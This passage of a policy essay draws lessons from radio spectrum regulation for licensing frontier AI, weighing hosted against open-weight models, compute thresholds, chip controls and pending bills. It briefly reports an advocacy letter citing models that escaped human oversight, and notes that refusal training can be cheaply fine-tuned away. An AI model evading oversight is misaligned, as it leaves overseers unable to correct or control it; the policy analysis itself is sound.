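Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate only the companies that spend the most on frontier AI, for example more than $1 billion a year. State legislatures have leaned the same way. CSIS found that by June 2026 states had passed modest laws modeled on existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills had failed. Wheeler is right that fraud and discrimination should be illegal whichever model somebody uses, and they already are. His argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, which only a few developers can currently create.

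CounterPunch's *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2026) takes the Federal Radio Commission of 1927 as a model for an AI agency. But that commission's main job was to keep radio stations from interfering with one another's signals, and AI models don't interfere with one another in that way.

Wheeler returned to the subject in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), this time drawing lessons from the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In that law, Congress tried to create competition by opening the parts of the network that established companies controlled. Wheeler sees similar chokepoints in AI's chips, cloud computing and models. He wants their owners to give rivals access on fair terms, subject to safety and security protections, and thinks regulators should settle this before turning to audits and other oversight.

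### Radio's conditions, applied to AI

The spectrum findings depended on facts about radio. Several of them hold for a hosted model, but few hold once a developer publishes the weights.

| Condition in radio | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Users share a scarce medium | No | No |
| Harm fades with distance | No | No |
| One device does little harm | Sometimes, and the developer can limit each account | Sometimes, but one person can run many copies |
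| Regulators can estimate the harm in advance | Partly, with tests | Partly, but the tests must also cover altered versions |
| Approval before sale covers nearly every unit | Yes | Only unaltered copies |
| Engineers can trace violators | Often, through the developer's records | Rarely |
| The harm ends when somebody switches the device off | Misuse of the model ends, but damage may remain | Nobody can switch off every copy |

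AI models do not share a medium as radio transmitters do, which removes the reason for capping the number of licenses but also means a regulator cannot count on the complaints from victims that helped the FCC. Victims of radio interference usually notice it and complain, as the FAA did when its weather displays went dark. A company whose network is hacked may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one.

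Distance protects most Wi-Fi users from one another's interference, but not from hacking, because an attack over the internet works about as well from another continent as from next door.

A low success rate in an AI model is also less reassuring than low power in a radio. In government tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. If that rate held and each attempt was independent, someone who ran 20 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real network would have defenders who might notice the first attempt, but attackers can choose among thousands of networks.

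### Open entry and unplanned uses

Open entry leads to unplanned uses in AI, as it did in spectrum. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes Wildbook, an open system that conservationists use to recognize individual animals in photographs. It also cites a test in which Meta's Llama 3.1 suggested diagnoses for difficult cases from a Boston hospital about as well as leading closed models did. But criminals also used an open model, GPT-J, to build WormGPT, which writes malicious software and convincing fraudulent emails.

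Radio had fewer harmful unplanned uses because the FCC capped every device's power before it knew what companies would make. CEI's *No Permission Needed* presents Wi-Fi as a success for innovation without permission. Companies could choose what Wi-Fi products to make without permission, but they had to work within limits that made most failures harmless to everyone else.

Supporters of licensing can reply that new uses seldom require frontier weights. A startup can build a product on a hosted model without the government's permission, just as software companies built applications for phones on licensed networks. Supporters of open release can answer that a host can turn a customer away, raise its price or retire the model. They can add that nobody in 1985 could have listed how people would use the unlicensed bands, so any list of the benefits of open weights is probably too short.

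Nobody can list harmful uses in advance either. The lesson is therefore a good reason to exempt most models from licensing, because misusing a weak model does limited damage, but it is a weaker reason to publish the weights of the most capable models.

### Rules without licenses

Unlicensed devices are still regulated, and that lesson applies to frontier AI with changes. *Unlicensed to kill: A brief history of the Part 15 rules* covers policy on these devices since 1938 and explains that the rules focus on a device's power and the form of its signal. The rules work because manufacturers build the limits in and most owners have no reason to remove them.

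Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weaker limit than the power limit built into a radio, because the people it is meant to stop have a strong reason to remove that training. Rules for an open-weight model therefore have to bind the developer before it publishes the weights. Leaving dangerous biological material out of the training data is the closest equivalent to a radio's power limit.

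Supporters of open release can fairly object that open weights are already regulated, since hacking and fraud are crimes with or without AI. Wheeler quotes Lina Khan, who then headed the Federal Trade Commission, as saying there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Supporters of licensing can reply that radio jammers are illegal to use, yet the FCC took more than a year to find one in a Florida case. Criminal law will deter people who expect to get caught, and someone who runs a model on a private server in another country may not expect that.

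### Permission that rises with potential harm

The FCC requires more of powerful devices than of weak ones. AI regulators can do the same, but they need a different way to measure potential harm and must be stricter about models they can't recall.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would scale developers' duties by training compute, revenue and AI spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), every developer of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to publish a report on it. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a yearly audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion would have to let an independent verification organization continuously assess their risks.

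None of these numbers predicts harm as well as a router's power does. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that could outperform many larger ones at programming. Models in its family do better when they have more time to work on a question. The same weights can therefore go from weak to strong when they run on a hundred servers instead of one. Radio testing would have the same problem if a router's range grew with the amount of electricity its owner bought.

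Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid some of this, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may then choose not to look for them. A company has a reason not to look if finding such an ability would bring it under the rules. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing which companies to cover based on their spending, then testing every leading model those companies make.

The FCC could safely impose few requirements on indoor routers, even though it can't switch them off, because each one transmits at low power. Nobody can switch off a frontier open-weight model either, but it may be very capable, so it should face a stricter test than a hosted model with the same abilities.

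Supporters of open release worry that thresholds will gradually cover ordinary developers. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years. The July bill would let the regulator raise its thresholds, but it might be slow to give up power.

Supporters of licensing worry that a test at release comes too late, because someone could steal the weights before then. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered licenses for training partly for this reason, though only for the highest-risk activities. Preventing theft is a good reason for security rules during development, but the regulator could set those rules without deciding whether each training run may begin.

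### Chips, data centers and the few large developers

Radio enforcement worked best against a few manufacturers with business to lose. This lesson holds for American frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of these companies at five to ten, which is few enough for a regulator to inspect, and each has offices, customers and bank accounts in the United States.

The nearest counterparts to radio manufacturers are probably the companies that make chips and those that own data centers. Nvidia and a few others design the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Like radios, chips are physical goods that somebody has to ship across borders. Data centers can't move, so their owners are even easier to hold responsible than the landlords of pirate stations.

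How much control this gives depends on what the chips are used for. A data-center chip from 2024 can realistically perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which would keep one such chip busy for about 3,000 years. Finishing in about 69 days would take 16,000 chips, and a company that buys or rents that many is hard to overlook.

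Fine-tuning the same model to remove its refusals takes only about $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. One chip could do that arithmetic in 17 hours, although the model is too large to fit comfortably in one chip's memory. Running a model can also take few chips. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so three 80-gigabyte chips could just hold it. Chip and data-center rules can therefore help a regulator find companies that train frontier models, but would rarely help it find people who have altered or misused one.

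Chipmakers also can't build in limits as easily as router makers, who can cap a device's transmission power. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic for a cancer study as for an attack on a hospital, so a rule for data centers would have to rely on records of who rented a large number of chips and why.

The lesson therefore applies, with changes. Supporters of licensing may object that ten American companies are the wrong ones, because Chinese developers publish the best open weights. Restricting exports of advanced chips could slow those developers, but it can't recall models they have already published.

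Supporters of open release may fear that control over a few chokepoints would help the companies that own them, which is close to Wheeler's concern in 2026. Fair access does conflict with safety here, because a cloud company would have to serve small developers fairly and also turn some of them away on safety grounds. If the law lets the company decide whom to turn away, it can use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor, so the government should set the safety test.

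### Discretion and favoritism

The lesson that discretion invites favoritism applies unchanged to frontier AI, because it concerns officials more than radio waves. In 1927 Congress told the Federal Radio Commission to serve the public interest but did not define the term. The commission reasoned that stations seeking large audiences to sell advertising could serve that interest best, according to the historian Allison Perlman, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting*.

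Broadcasters also learned to comply without being ordered to. The Washington Examiner opinion article *FDR weaponized the airwaves. Now Trump’s FCC is doing it again* says that their trade association marked Franklin Roosevelt's inauguration in 1933 by announcing that member stations would carry any speech of his at a moment's notice. The policy was officially voluntary, as AI developers' cooperation with the government is today.

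*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Officials then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety. This shows how a registration requirement can become a license without a new law. But China already censored the internet, so the FCC's treatment of ABC is better evidence of what an American agency would do.

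Supporters of licensing can reply that companies have discretion too. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules." They cited models that had escaped human oversight and companies that had not been fully open about it. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules.

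Loesel would keep testing voluntary, so that officials have no approval to withhold. But in June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's models without any licensing law, which undermines this solution. A statute would probably leave officials less room for favoritism than they have now if it defined danger narrowly and included a right to go to court, but it might leave them more if it only required them to block "unsafe" models.

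### Mistakes that last

The FCC usually allows a technology within limits and corrects the rules later, an approach it still defends. When it considered unlicensed transmissions from space, the FCC (2026) wrote that it would protect existing users but would not "lock in prescriptive technical rules" before industry practice had matured. Whether AI regulators can also allow first and correct later depends on how long their mistakes last.

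Here is an example with invented numbers. A regulator rules on 20 models a year and wrongly allows one in ten, or two a year. Each of these causes $10 million of harm a month for as long as people can use it. The total harm from one year's decisions is

$$H = n \times e \times h \times T$$

Here $n$ is the number of decisions, $e$ is the error rate, $h$ is the harm per month and $T$ is the number of months a mistake lasts. Suppose a developer can withdraw a hosted model after one month, but people keep using copies of an open-weight model for three years.

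| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly allowed each year | 2 | 2 |
| How long each mistake lasts | 1 month | 36 months |
| Mistakes in effect at any one time, on average | 0.17 | 6 |
| Harm from one year's decisions | $20 million | $720 million |

The regulator has an error rate of one in 10 in both columns. To limit the harm from open-weight models to $20 million as well, it would have to cut that rate to one in 360, which is one mistake every 18 years at 20 decisions a year.

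Approval before release has costs too. Suppose that it would prevent both mistakes but delay two safe models by six months each, and that each month of delay costs $10 million in lost benefits. The delays would cost $120 million a year. Approval would then be worth its cost for open-weight models, where it prevents $720 million of harm, but not for hosted models, where it prevents only $20 million.

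The government's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show how quickly hosted access can change. Anthropic disabled both models on the night of the order (Kahn, 2026). The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Whether or not either was a mistake, the original release and the order each lasted less than a month.

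Allowing first and correcting later therefore works for most hosted models but not for frontier weights. Supporters of open release reasonably object that if another developer publishes an equally capable model four months later, blocking the first one prevents only four months of harm, even though copies of it would have lasted for years. In the example, requiring approval would then prevent $80 million of harm and cost $120 million in delays. The harm prevented would equal the cost of delays if the blocked model would have been ahead of every other open-weight model for six months.

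Supporters of licensing can object to the first part. Switching off a model ends its use but doesn't reverse deaths or data theft. A single disaster in the first month could do more harm than years of ordinary fraud, and the formula doesn't account for this because it spreads harm evenly over time. Radio regulators were more careful for the same reason when 5G signals might have affected aircraft altimeters. A hosted model that could help cause such a disaster needs testing before release as well.

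### Approval before release

Congress is considering two broad designs. The first, which the MONITOR Act follows, requires developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers another such bill, which would bar developers from releasing a model, including an open-source one, unless they had complied with a federal evaluation.

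This design suits open weights because the government acts before release, while it still can. But it also delays hosted models whose problems a developer could fix later, and it requires a lot of testing. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that reliable tests for some of the main risks, and enough certified assessors to run them, don't exist yet. The institute expects both to take years to develop.

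Suppose that evaluators can test 10 models a year and developers submit 14. If the law lets developers release a model once a deadline has passed, four models a year are released untested. If the law makes developers wait, the queue grows by four a year, and by the end of the third year it holds 12 models, more than evaluators can test in a year. Evaluators could also rush, as the FCC did with CB applications, and grant licenses after checking almost nothing.

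A weaker version of licensing needs less government capacity. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, under which developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release but would not need its approval. Officials could warn the companies whose software was at risk. For an open-weight model, though, they may be able to do no more than that unless another law let them stop the release.

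### General standards with a power to block

Under the second design, developers follow general standards and may release a model unless the government steps in. The bill senators were discussing in September follows this design. Stan reports that the government could block an unsafe model and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a law could keep such a power narrow. The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Federal officials could not use another law to restrict a model on the same grounds, which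 would probably have ruled out the way they used export controls in June.

These limits apply the lesson about discretion well. In the example above, wrongly blocking two safe models for 45 days each would cost the public $30 million, a quarter of the cost of six-month delays. A broadcaster threatened by the FCC can wait much longer for an answer.

But the definition of catastrophe misses large harms that build up over many smaller incidents, because it requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If criminals used a model to carry out 10,000 thefts of $200,000 each, they would take $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. Interference from weak radio transmitters adds up in the same way. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the July bill "a visibility bill at heart," and for harms of this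 kind the bill would offer little beyond reports and audits.

The power to block would also come too late for many open-weight models. A verification organization would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers would be required to have one. A smaller company that trained a frontier model could publish its report and the weights on the same day, before any official had read the report.

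The two designs would work better together. General standards could apply to hosted models, with short blocking orders for emergencies and tests before release where a single misuse could be disastrous. A developer would need approval to publish the weights of a model near the frontier, after independent evaluators had tested the model with its safeguards removed. The regulator would then decide far fewer cases and spend most of its effort on decisions it couldn't reverse.

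Developers of open models would object, correctly, that this rule favors companies that sell hosted access. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to models more capable than any open-weight model already available anywhere. An American developer could then publish its model once a foreign company had published an equally capable one. Supporters of licensing would complain that this could let the least careful developer in the world set the American standard. But even if the ban stayed, people who wanted to misuse the foreign model would still have it.
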